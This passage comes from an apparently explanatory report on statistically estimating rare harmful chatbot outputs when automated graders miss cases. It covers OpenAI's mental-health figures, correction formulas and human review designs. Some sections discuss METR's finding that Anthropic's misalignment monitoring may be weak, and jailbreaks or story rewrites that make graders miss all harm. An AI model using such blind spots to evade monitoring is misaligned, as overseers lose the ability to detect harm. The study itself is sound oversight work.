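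People also have to read what such a system finds. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

Because relevant conversations are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen to be difficult. It built these tests around cases that existing models did not yet handle well (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). AI graders score the answers, and OpenAI states that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

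### Why the graders' and clinicians' results are not comparable

OpenAI reported the effect of an October 2025 update to GPT-5 in three ways. The table converts the AI graders' scores into shares of answers that failed.

| Topic | Fall in non-compliant replies in real use, compared with August GPT-5 | Answers failed by AI graders on hard tests, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | Fall in undesired answers according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
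|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% to 9% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% to 8% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 80% | 50% to 3% | 42% |

For psychosis and mania, the graders' results show an 89% fall in failures, and the clinicians' results show a 39% fall. Both figures could be right, because the graders compared the October version of GPT-5 with the August version, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. If GPT-4o failed on 13 conversations in 100, August GPT-5 on 73 and October GPT-5 on 8, the October model's failures would be 38% lower than GPT-4o's and 89% lower than August GPT-5's.

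The choice of test cases may also have enlarged the graders' result. Existing models score poorly by design on a test made up of cases they handled badly. A new model that is no better overall but has different weaknesses would score higher. This may partly explain why, for two of the three topics, the fall was smaller in real use than on the hard tests, although both comparisons used August GPT-5 as the baseline.

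OpenAI could settle the question by running its graders on the more than 1,800 answers that clinicians rated and calculating the graders' sensitivity and false alarm rate on difficult cases. The clinicians' labels would be an imperfect reference, since clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable. That would be a κ of about 0.42 to 0.54 if half the answers were undesirable, and lower if undesirable answers were less common.

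OpenAI's later announcement, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports further improvements but no new prevalence figures. On difficult long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The announcement gives no baseline, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

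The same update concerns risk that becomes visible only over time, sometimes across separate conversations. A request can look harmless until one reads it alongside something the user wrote days earlier. A grader that sees one conversation at a time would pass a dangerous answer to such a request. A human rater who saw only the same conversation would also pass it, so the two would agree on the wrong grade.

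Evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that the remaining failures are getting harder to recognise. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI systems. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. If subtle cases make up a larger share of the remaining harm, a grader's sensitivity can fall even if the grader hasn't changed.

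### What unread passes can hide

MagicSchool's six months of records show how little we can learn about missed failures from flags alone. Suppose the second model was right and 6% of the 140,000 recorded failures, or 8,400, were real. The graders' sensitivity then depends only on how many of the 2.36 million passes were missed failures.

| Real failures among passes | Number missed | Sensitivity |
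|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 236 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 2,360 | 78% |
| 1% | 23,600 | 26% |

The production record is equally consistent with all three rows. Another six months of checking flagged items would not help tell them apart, because reviewers would still not read the items the grader passed.

A fall in the number of flags is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful replies a week and a grader catches 80. After an update, the model produces 60, but they are subtler and the grader catches only 28. Flagged replies have fallen by 65%, while harmful replies have fallen by 40%. If OpenAI's figures for real use come from automated graders, they could overstate the fall in harm in the same way, although its clinicians also found a clear improvement.

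Outside reports sometimes expose what a company's own systems missed. Chakarian (2026) covered one such report for the *Los Angeles Times* in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. Such cases show that misses happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many others went unreported.

The stakes are highest when a developer treats the absence of alarms as evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the monitor detects real problems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and that the monitor raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. If the monitor detects 90% of real problems, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of a problem from 10% to about 1%. If it detects only 20%, the chance falls to about 8.6%.

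Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) faces this difficulty in assessing whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It argues in part that severe unknown misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. An appendix describes automated monitoring of how the models behave when used inside the company. The Next Web reported that Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from very low in February.

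METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards or to alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

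This is an expert judgement, not a measurement. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR states that the company redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change before publication.

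## Correcting a measured harm rate with human labels

A grader's flag rate is the share of outputs it flags. This differs from the true harm rate unless false alarms and misses cancel out, but a developer who knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake can work out the true harm rate from the flag rate. The developer estimates these error rates from a calibration sample, a set of outputs that both people and the grader have labelled.

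### The Rogan–Gladen formula

The grader flags a share of the harmful outputs equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the harmless ones equal to one minus its specificity. So

flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for the true rate gives

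true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI graders. The numerator subtracts the false alarms the grader would raise if every output were harmless. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to harm.

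Unlike multiplying by precision, the Rogan–Gladen formula also corrects for harmful outputs that the grader missed. For Qwen2.5-7B in Gao's test of jailbreak graders, multiplying by precision left the harm rate at 8%, while the formula gives the true rate of 45%. The formula always recovers the true rate when the error rates are measured on the same outputs.

Low prevalence is much harder. Take the grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, used where 0.1% of outputs are harmful. It flags 2.08% of them, and the formula gives

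(0.0208 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0008 / 0.78 ≈ 0.1%

The estimate is correct, but it depends on a very small difference between the flag rate and the false alarm rate. With the same flag rate and a slightly different false alarm rate, the estimate would change greatly.

| Specificity | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.985 | 0.7% |
| 0.980 | 0.1% |
| 0.975 | −0.5% |

An error in sensitivity matters much less here. If the true sensitivity were 0.60 instead of 0.80, the estimate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.14%.

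Knowing specificity to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 human-labelled harmless items. Half a point is still five times the harm rate in this example. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty that remains, rewritten here so that a positive label means harm:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − R)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + R² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

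F is the flag rate on n graded outputs, R is the estimated harm rate, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful items in the calibration sample. With 100,000 graded outputs, 3,000 harmless items and 100 harmful ones, the middle term makes up 97% of the total. The 95% interval extends about 0.65 percentage points either side of the estimate, so the data are consistent with any harm rate from zero to about 0.75%.

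### When counting by hand is better

A developer could instead have humans label random outputs and count the harmful ones. Estimating a harm rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points this way takes about 15,000 labels. Reaching the same precision with the Rogan–Gladen formula takes about 500,000 human-labelled harmless items, even with unlimited grader labels.

Lee and colleagues derive the general condition. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, and the calibration sample is large and random, the corrected estimate is more precise than a count by hand only when

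true rate × (1 − true rate) > q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

The true rate has to lie between about 17% and 83% for a grader that is right 90% of the time, and between about 1% and 99% for one that is right 99% of the time. At a harm rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 0.80, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.05%.

This standard is hard to meet even for common outcomes. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini met the standard on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers. The formula is therefore most attractive when a developer already has a calibration sample and can reuse it.

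### Testing whether harm is below a limit

Sometimes a developer needs to know only whether the harm rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a test for this purpose. They calculate the flag rate expected from a model whose harm rate equals the limit, subtract a margin for uncertainty in all the estimates, and pass the model being tested only if its flag rate is below the result.

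With the same grader and a 1% limit on the harm rate, a model exactly at the limit would have a flag rate of 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.78 = 2.78%. With the 3,000 harmless and 100 harmful items above, and a 5% risk of passing a model that is at the limit, the margin lowers the threshold to 2.35%. The observed flag rate of 2.08% is below that, so the model passes. With only 300 harmless items, the threshold falls to about 1.5%. Even a model that never produced harm would then usually fail, because false alarms alone would put its flag rate near 2%. Such a model would also usually fail with 3,000 harmless items if the limit were 0.2%.

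Feng and colleagues use the term "oracle gap" for the statistical power lost because the grader's error rates have to be estimated. In their illustration, with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels, every practical method did worse than a version given the exact error rates.

The test also has a weakness when the calibration sample contains few harmful items. If there are only ten and the grader catches them all, the formula treats its sensitivity as exactly 100%, although the result is consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%. The test could then pass a model whose harm rate is above the limit. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem in their interval by adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss, which turns ten out of ten into 11 out of 12.

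### When the grader flags nothing

A grader that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. Its flag rate is also 0, so the formula becomes

(0 + 1 − 1) / (0 + 1 − 1) = 0 / 0

which has no value. Every true rate from 0% to 100% would have produced the same flags, as with the coffee-ordering agent's quality gate, which passed all the defective conversations. A larger calibration sample would only confirm that the grader gives no information.

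The result means something different if the grader did catch harm in the calibration sample. Suppose its specificity in that sample was 0.98 and it flags none of 1,000 new outputs. The formula gives a harm rate of −2.6%, which is impossible. The grader should have raised about 20 false alarms even if every output was harmless, so the grader or the outputs have probably changed since calibration.

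An absence of flags is informative only if the grader has almost no false alarms and a known sensitivity. If the grader catches 80% of harmful outputs and flags none of 10,000 independent outputs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the harm rate at about 3 / (0.80 × 10,000), or 0.04%. The limit would be higher if the grader's true sensitivity were below 80%.

### Prediction-powered inference

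Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does not need the grader's sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the outputs that the developer wants to measure. The difference between the human harm rate and the grader's flag rate on that sample then serves as a correction to the flag rate on all outputs:

estimate = flag rate on all outputs + (human harm rate on sample − flag rate on sample)

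A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the grader counts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it in a form equivalent to

estimate = human harm rate on sample + λ × (flag rate on all outputs − flag rate on sample)

With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the grader. Researchers choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise.

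Suppose people label 3,000 random outputs and find three harmful ones (0.1%). The grader flags 70 of those 3,000 (2.33%) and 2.08% of all outputs. Plain PPI gives 2.08% + 0.1% − 2.33% = −0.15%, an impossible rate that is no better than the failures of the Rogan–Gladen formula. The best λ for this grader is only about 0.04, and with it PPI++ gives 0.09%.

PPI++ avoids absurd answers here by giving the grader's labels almost no weight. Even with unlimited grader labels, it is only as precise as using human labels alone with a sample about 3% larger. The same grader can save much more human work when harm is common. If half the outputs were harmful, PPI++ would be as precise as a human-labeled sample 2.7 times as large.

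Chen and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, no standard method is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ when labels are yes-or-no and samples are large. PPI++ is then equivalent to using the human labels to estimate both terms of the full formula given earlier for jailbreak outputs, one for flagged outputs and one for passed outputs.

The two approaches need different things from the calibration sample.

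| | Rogan–Gladen | PPI and PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| What must hold | Sensitivity and specificity are the same in the calibration sample and in the outputs measured | The calibration sample is a random draw from the outputs measured |
| Can the sample have a different harm rate? | Yes | Not without reweighting |
| Can the grader be worse on some kinds of harm? | Yes, if the mix of kinds stays the same | Yes |

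If the calibration sample is enriched so that half its items are harmful, the grader flags 41% of the sample and people label 50% of it harmful. Plain PPI would add the nine-point difference to the flag rate of 2.08% and report a harm rate of 11%, over a hundred times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give the correct 0.1%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that held the true rate at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration sample from 25% to 75%. PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate was not.

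### Coverage and width in tests

A confidence interval's coverage is the share of repeated studies in which it contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Each simulated study had 1,000 graded answers and 200 calibration items, and they ran 10,000 studies at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels. The corrected intervals had coverage close to 95% at every level.

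An interval can have good coverage and still be too wide to be useful. If 5% of the answers in that simulation were wrong, the formula above gives an interval from zero to about 15%.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on simulated sets of 2,000 outputs. The true rate ranged from 10% to 90%, the grader's sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8, and the number of human labels ranged from about 20 to 200. Intervals from all the corrected methods contained the true rate close to the intended 90% of the time, though Rogan–Gladen intervals contained it more often than that when there were few human labels. For the weakest graders, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

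They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. They split the votes at random 1,000 times, each time using a tenth of them as the calibration sample.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | From 0% to nearly 100% | Not comparable |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76–96 points |
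| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 35–44 points |
| PPI++ | Close to 90% | 27–30 points |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals are 76 to 96 points wide, so they rule out almost no harm rates. PPI++ is clearly better, but the 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration sample would alone give an interval roughly 24 to 26 points wide. The grader labels therefore added little or no precision, as expected given that both graders often disagreed with the voters.

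Neither simulation included a non-zero harm rate below 5%, so their good coverage is weak evidence about rare harm. If 0.1% of outputs were harmful, a sample of 200 would usually contain no harmful ones. No method could then estimate sensitivity, and there would be no way to tell which λ is best.

### Putting limits on the grader's errors

A developer with few human labels could restrict the grader's error rates to plausible values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this with constrained maximum likelihood. The method searches for the harm rate, sensitivity and false alarm rate that make the observed labels most probable, while keeping the error rates within set limits.

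Shen and colleagues set the limits using the same human labels that the method uses for the estimate, though the limits could also come from outside knowledge, such as an earlier validation study. Each limit is one end of a 75% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 75% probability given the data and a neutral starting assumption. For example, if a grader caught eight of ten harmful items, its sensitivity would be limited to between about 60% and 88%. The true value will often lie outside such narrow limits, and Shen and colleagues accept the resulting bias in return for less random variation.

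On two public datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe chatbot answers, this method reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that sorts outputs by the grader's confidence and estimates each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The reductions were largest with the fewest human labels. Shen and colleagues do not report interval coverage, so these results do not show whether the method's intervals contain the true rate as often as they should.

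The method did badly in the test closest to rare harm, where the true rate was 1%. The average estimate was about 2%, even for a grader with 99% sensitivity and specificity. With that grader and 100 human labels, the mean squared error was 0.006, some 60 times larger than the error of about 0.0001 expected from counting the harmful items among 100 random outputs. The method probably did badly because over a third of such samples contain no harmful item, so the labels provide almost no information about the grader's sensitivity.

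In their theory, the limit on the false alarm rate matters most when harm is rare. To a first approximation, an error in the assumed false alarm rate biases the estimate (1 − true harm rate) / true harm rate times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity, or 999 times as much at a harm rate of 0.1%. A developer who sets the limits from judgement would need to know the false alarm rate far more precisely than most people could guess it.

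### Using a calibration sample on a new model

Human labels are expensive, so developers have a reason to calibrate a grader once and apply the correction to every model they test. Lee and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the grader and its instructions stay the same. But a grader's error rates also depend on the answers it grades. The HarmBench grader, for example, had a higher miss rate on answers rewritten as stories. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could make their assumption false, and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers.

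Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, works out what happens when the error rates differ. If a developer calibrates on an old model and measures a new one, the error in the estimate is

[true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × change in specificity] / J

where J comes from the old model. The table applies this to a grader calibrated at a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98.

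| Change after calibration | True harm rate | Flag rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| New model's harmless answers cause more false alarms (specificity 0.975) | 0.1% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Attack succeeds on 10% of outputs, and the grader catches a tenth of the harm | 10% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Attack succeeds on 10% of outputs, and the grader catches none of the harm | 10% | 1.8% | −0.3% |

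In the last row, the attack makes the model a hundred times more harmful, but the corrected estimate falls below zero. A miss rate of 100% is plausible, since WildGuard missed every harmful answer under one of the attacks described earlier. The confidence interval does not reflect this error because it covers only chance variation in the samples.

Fiedler tested reuse on real data with two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The graders read each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether it led to the correct option. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the grader.

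| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Reusing Qwen's calibration for Gemma gave a worse result than no correction and put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Mistral Large had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and the formula treated this difference as poor performance by Gemma. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value. All the estimates depend on one random split of the questions, so that miss could be due to chance.

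Fiedler recommends comparing J between models before sharing a calibration sample. This check would have exposed the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance for both graders. With Mistral Large as the grader, shared calibration in mathematics still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero, even though the models were practically tied.

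When harm is rare, adequately checking that a grader's error rates carry over from one model to another takes more labels than reusing those rates saves. Confirming that specificity differs by less than half a percentage point between two models takes about 6,000 labelled harmless items from each, while measuring it that precisely on the new model alone takes about 3,000. Switching to PPI++ does not help, because it reduces to the Rogan–Gladen formula when its calibration labels come from another model. Reusing error rates is easier to defend when harm is common and the grader is accurate, or when separate checks have found similar error rates across models, as FAR.AI reported for those on its leaderboard.

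Researchers can correct the measured harm rate for a set of outputs, including outputs from a known attack, by having humans label a new random sample of them. The corrected rate applies only to the attack as it was when they collected the outputs. If an attacker later finds a better attack, both the harm rate and the grader's errors change.

All these methods estimate the harm rate that the human raters would have reported, so the corrected figure depends on whose labels the developer uses. In the study of partial responses described earlier, two raters put the rate at 15.3% and 9.8%.

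### A good estimate does not make single verdicts reliable

Correcting the measured harm rate does not change any individual label. Even if a developer correctly estimates that 0.1% of outputs are harmful, only about 4% of the flags from the grader in the running example are correct. The estimate does not show which flags those are, or which harmful outputs the grader missed.

In Gao's test, by contrast, 94% of the outputs that Qwen2.5-7B flagged were harmful, so a single flag deserved attention even though the overall flag rate was far too low.

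A corrected rate is enough for decisions about a whole set of outputs, such as whether a new model produces less harm than the last one. Blocking a reply or alerting a clinician depends on a single verdict, so the reliability of those decisions depends on how often the grader's flags and passes are right for outputs of that kind. Individual verdicts also matter when a developer trains a model on a grader's scores, because each score affects what the model learns. If the grader passes a harmful answer and the model is rewarded for it, correcting the average later does not undo that reward.

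## Choosing which outputs humans review

Every correction described so far depends on human labels, but people can read only a small share of a model's outputs. Depending on which outputs they read, they can learn a good deal or nothing about the harm a grader misses from the same number of labels.

### Four ways to spend the labels

| Design | Can it estimate prevalence? | Can it estimate sensitivity? |
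|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all outputs | Yes | Yes, but very imprecisely when harm is rare |
| Sample by grader score, with known probabilities | Yes | Yes, usually more precisely |
| Hand-built severe cases | No | Only for cases like the ones people built |
| Adversarial search | No | No |

Random sampling is the simplest design and needs the fewest assumptions. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show why it works well for raw agreement and badly for sensitivity. Every labelled output contributes to an estimate of agreement, but only the harmful ones contribute to an estimate of sensitivity. For a 95% margin of error w, the number of random outputs needed is about

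3.84 × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (w² × prevalence)

Estimating a raw agreement of 98% to within one percentage point takes about 750 random outputs, however rare harm is. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 61 harmful outputs. If 0.1% of outputs are harmful, finding that many takes about 61,000 random outputs. Small random samples often contain no failures. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 1,024 sampled outputs contained no failures for 30 of 49 targets, so direct counting gave only an upper limit on their failure rates.

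In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tried random sampling on real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Four of the six researchers work at the company. Clinicians who could not see the AI grader's labels read 600 random conversations and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The grader had flagged all six, so its measured sensitivity was 100%, but with only six cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.

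Ash offered crisis resources in all six conversations that called for them. Stamatis and colleagues apply the rule of three and conclude that Ash fails to offer needed resources in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But six cases are so few that Ash could still fail in up to 39% of the conversations that call for crisis resources.

Their wider audit found three failures among the 800 conversations that the grader flagged out of 20,000. If the grader's sensitivity is as low as 54%, the estimate rises to about 5.5 failures. This adjustment assumes that Ash fails no more often in conversations the grader misses than in those it catches, which is doubtful if Ash and the grader both miss indirect language. The estimate from the random sample doesn't depend on this assumption, but it allows for up to 100 failures.

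A developer can find more harmful outputs with the same number of labels by giving outputs with high grader scores a better chance of review. The results can still represent the whole set if the developer records each output's chance of review and weights the reviewed outputs accordingly. For example, a reviewed output that had a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 outputs. Statisticians call this importance sampling. *Metric Match* (2026) describes it as a way to make a corrected estimate more accurate for a fixed labelling budget.

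The method works only if every output has some chance of review. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a common alternative in which people label only the items a model is least confident about. Outputs that a grader confidently passes then have no chance of review, and no weighting can account for the harmful ones among them. The video platform in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) avoids this problem by having people check a sample of the confident model labels it accepts automatically, as well as reviewing the uncertain ones.

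Hand-built cases guarantee enough harmful items, but they cannot measure prevalence because their authors decide how many to include. A grader's sensitivity on these cases applies to the kinds of harm the authors thought of and made recognisable, as with MagicSchool's severe-case set.

In an adversarial search, people or programs look for outputs that the grader mislabels. The number they find depends on how hard they look and where, so it measures neither prevalence nor sensitivity. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) draws this distinction for failures in general, separating methods that estimate how likely a harmful output is from its own method, which only ranks prompts for further testing. A search can find a weakness that 100,000 random outputs would never reveal, and one reproducible example proves that the weakness exists. An unsuccessful search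 is weaker evidence that there is no weakness, because a more persistent attacker might have found one.

### A two-stage review

In the simplest design with known selection probabilities, an output's chance of human review depends only on whether the grader flagged it. Suppose a grader labels 100,000 outputs and flags 2,000. People review a random 500 of the flagged outputs and find that 20 (4%) are harmful, which implies about 80 harmful outputs among all 2,000.

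Human reviewers also check a random 2,000 of the 98,000 unflagged outputs. Each sampled output represents 49 unflagged outputs, so every harmful one they find adds 49 to the estimated number of harmful outputs the grader missed.

| Harmful outputs found among 2,000 unflagged | Estimated number missed | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 49 | 80 / 129 = 62% |
| 2 | 98 | 80 / 178 = 45% |
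| 3 | 147 | 80 / 227 = 35% |

If reviewers find no harmful outputs, the grader may still have missed some. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 2,000 unflagged outputs could be harmful, which would mean about 147 misses and a sensitivity as low as 35%. Finding one is hardly more precise, since it is consistent with anything from one miss to about 270, or a sensitivity between about 23% and 98%. The real uncertainty is wider, because this range treats the figure of 80 as exact.

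The prevalence estimate is better. With one harmful output among the unflagged ones, the estimated total is 129, or 0.13% of all outputs. The 2,500 labels measure this rate about as precisely as 4,800 random labels would, because people read a quarter of the small group where harm is most concentrated.

Without the second stage, the labels would provide no information about misses, the same verification bias that affected the audit of jailbreak graders. But showing that sensitivity is at least 90% would take far more work. If 80 flagged outputs are harmful, a sensitivity of at least 90% means the grader missed no more than eight others. To show this, people would have to read about 28,000 unflagged outputs and find none harmful.

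A developer might try to save labels by concentrating human review on borderline scores. Suppose that 8,000 of the unflagged outputs scored just below the threshold, and that people review 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 90,000. If they find five harmful outputs in the borderline group and none in the rest, the estimate is 40 misses and a sensitivity of 67%. But each output reviewed in the second group represents 90, so finding no harm among 1,000 still allows for about 270 more misses, which would reduce sensitivity to only 21%. Concentrating on borderline outputs gives a better estimate if most misses are near the threshold, but it weakens the guarantee about outputs that scored far below it, which may well include disguised or adversarial harm.

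Mistakes by the human reviewers can also distort the estimate. If they wrongly call one harmless output in a thousand harmful, they will report about two harmful outputs among the 2,000 unflagged ones even if the grader missed none, and the grader's estimated sensitivity would then be 45%. A second reviewer should therefore check every unflagged output that the first one called harmful. This catches only false alarms, so the second reviewer also needs to read some of the outputs that the first one called harmless.

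The share of unflagged outputs that are harmful is easy to mistake for the miss rate. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) reports a "false negative rate" of 1.7%, based on six missed cases that people found in 361 unflagged posts. The same calculation in the two-stage example would give 0.05% (1 in 2,000), even though the grader's estimated miss rate is 38%.

### How many outputs need a human rating

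Kim, of Stanford's psychiatry department, turns this kind of review into a general plan. The grader rates every output, and experts rate a subset chosen with known probabilities. The aim is still to measure expert ratings, and the grader's ratings help fill in the missing ones.

A doubly robust estimator combines the two. It starts with a prediction of the human rating for every output, which can simply be the grader's label. For each output that an expert reviewed, it adds a correction:

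estimate = average over all outputs of [prediction + (human rating − prediction) / chance of review]

The second term is zero for outputs nobody reviewed. "Doubly robust" means the estimate is valid in large samples if either the predictions or the chances of review are right. Researchers usually have to guess why data are missing, but here they set the chances of review themselves, so a poor grader makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

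In the two-stage example, the grader labels 2,000 outputs harmful. Human reviewers found that 480 of the 500 flags they checked were false alarms. Each represents four outputs, so correcting for them removes 1,920 from the estimate. The one harmful output the grader missed adds 49, for a total of 129. Predicting that every output is harmless gives the same total, because the 20 confirmed flags add 80 and the miss adds 49. If every output has the same chance of review and the grader's label is the prediction, the estimator is the same as plain prediction-powered inference.

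Kim uses the estimator's variance to work out how many ratings a study needs:

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − π)/π × (1 − ρ²)]

Here n* is the number of human ratings the study would need without a grader, N is the number of outputs that the grader rates, and π is the share of those that experts also rate. ρ² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the predictions. Solving for the number of human ratings n, which equals πN, gives

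n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

If a study would need 200 human ratings without a grader and ρ² is 0.70, then 65 human ratings and 2,000 grader ratings give the same precision. With only 400 grader ratings, it needs about 92 human ratings. The number of human ratings cannot fall below (1 − ρ²) times the number needed without a grader, which is 60 here, however many outputs the grader rates. A weak grader saves few human ratings. If a study would need 100 human ratings without a grader, doubling the grader ratings from 200 to 400 cuts the human ratings needed from 33 to 25 when ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 when ρ² is 0.1.

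These are numerical illustrations, and none concerns rare harm. The earlier example grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. Its ρ² is about 0.63 when half the outputs are harmful but only 0.03 when 0.1% are, which is why it saved so little human work with PPI++.

The value of ρ² has to come from a pilot study, and Kim warns that an overestimate leaves a study with too few human ratings. A pilot on a sample enriched with harmful outputs would overestimate ρ². If half the pilot's outputs were harmful, the formula could suggest about 5,600 human labels for a study that needs at least 14,550.

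Experts can also rate a larger share of the outputs on which the grader is less reliable. In one of Kim's examples, the grader has a ρ² of 0.8 on 500 outputs of one type and 0.3 on 500 of another. The best plan uses 33 human ratings for the first type and 61 for the second, 94 in all. A badly chosen split requires 195 for the same precision. Compared with reviewing the same share of both types, the best split saves at most 12.9% in Kim's examples, and barely 2% when the grader's reliability differs only moderately between the types.

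The savings can be larger for rare harm because Kim's formula assumes that human ratings vary by the same amount within every type. In fact, the amount of variation differs greatly between flagged and unflagged outputs, which is why the two-stage review did as well as nearly twice as many random labels. In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) derive the more general rule that reviewers should check more outputs from groups where the model's errors vary most.

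Kim accepts that graders may replace people in low-stakes settings where the quality being measured is well defined. In safety and mental health, Kim wants expert ratings to remain the standard because these assessments involve value judgements and undetected errors can have serious consequences. To show what an overall agreement figure can hide, Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted κ between experts and graders ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. Kim also expects health regulators to ask for planned sample sizes and a stated precision, as they do in clinical trials, instead of agreement figures.

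This method can use a grader that doesn't agree closely with experts, since even a mediocre one somewhat reduces the number of human ratings needed. But the method treats expert ratings as correct, and Kim acknowledges that it does not solve the problem of inconsistent experts.

### Measuring rare violations at Pinterest

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has sampled content by risk score every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. The content comes from users rather than a language model, but the sampling problem is the same.

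Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

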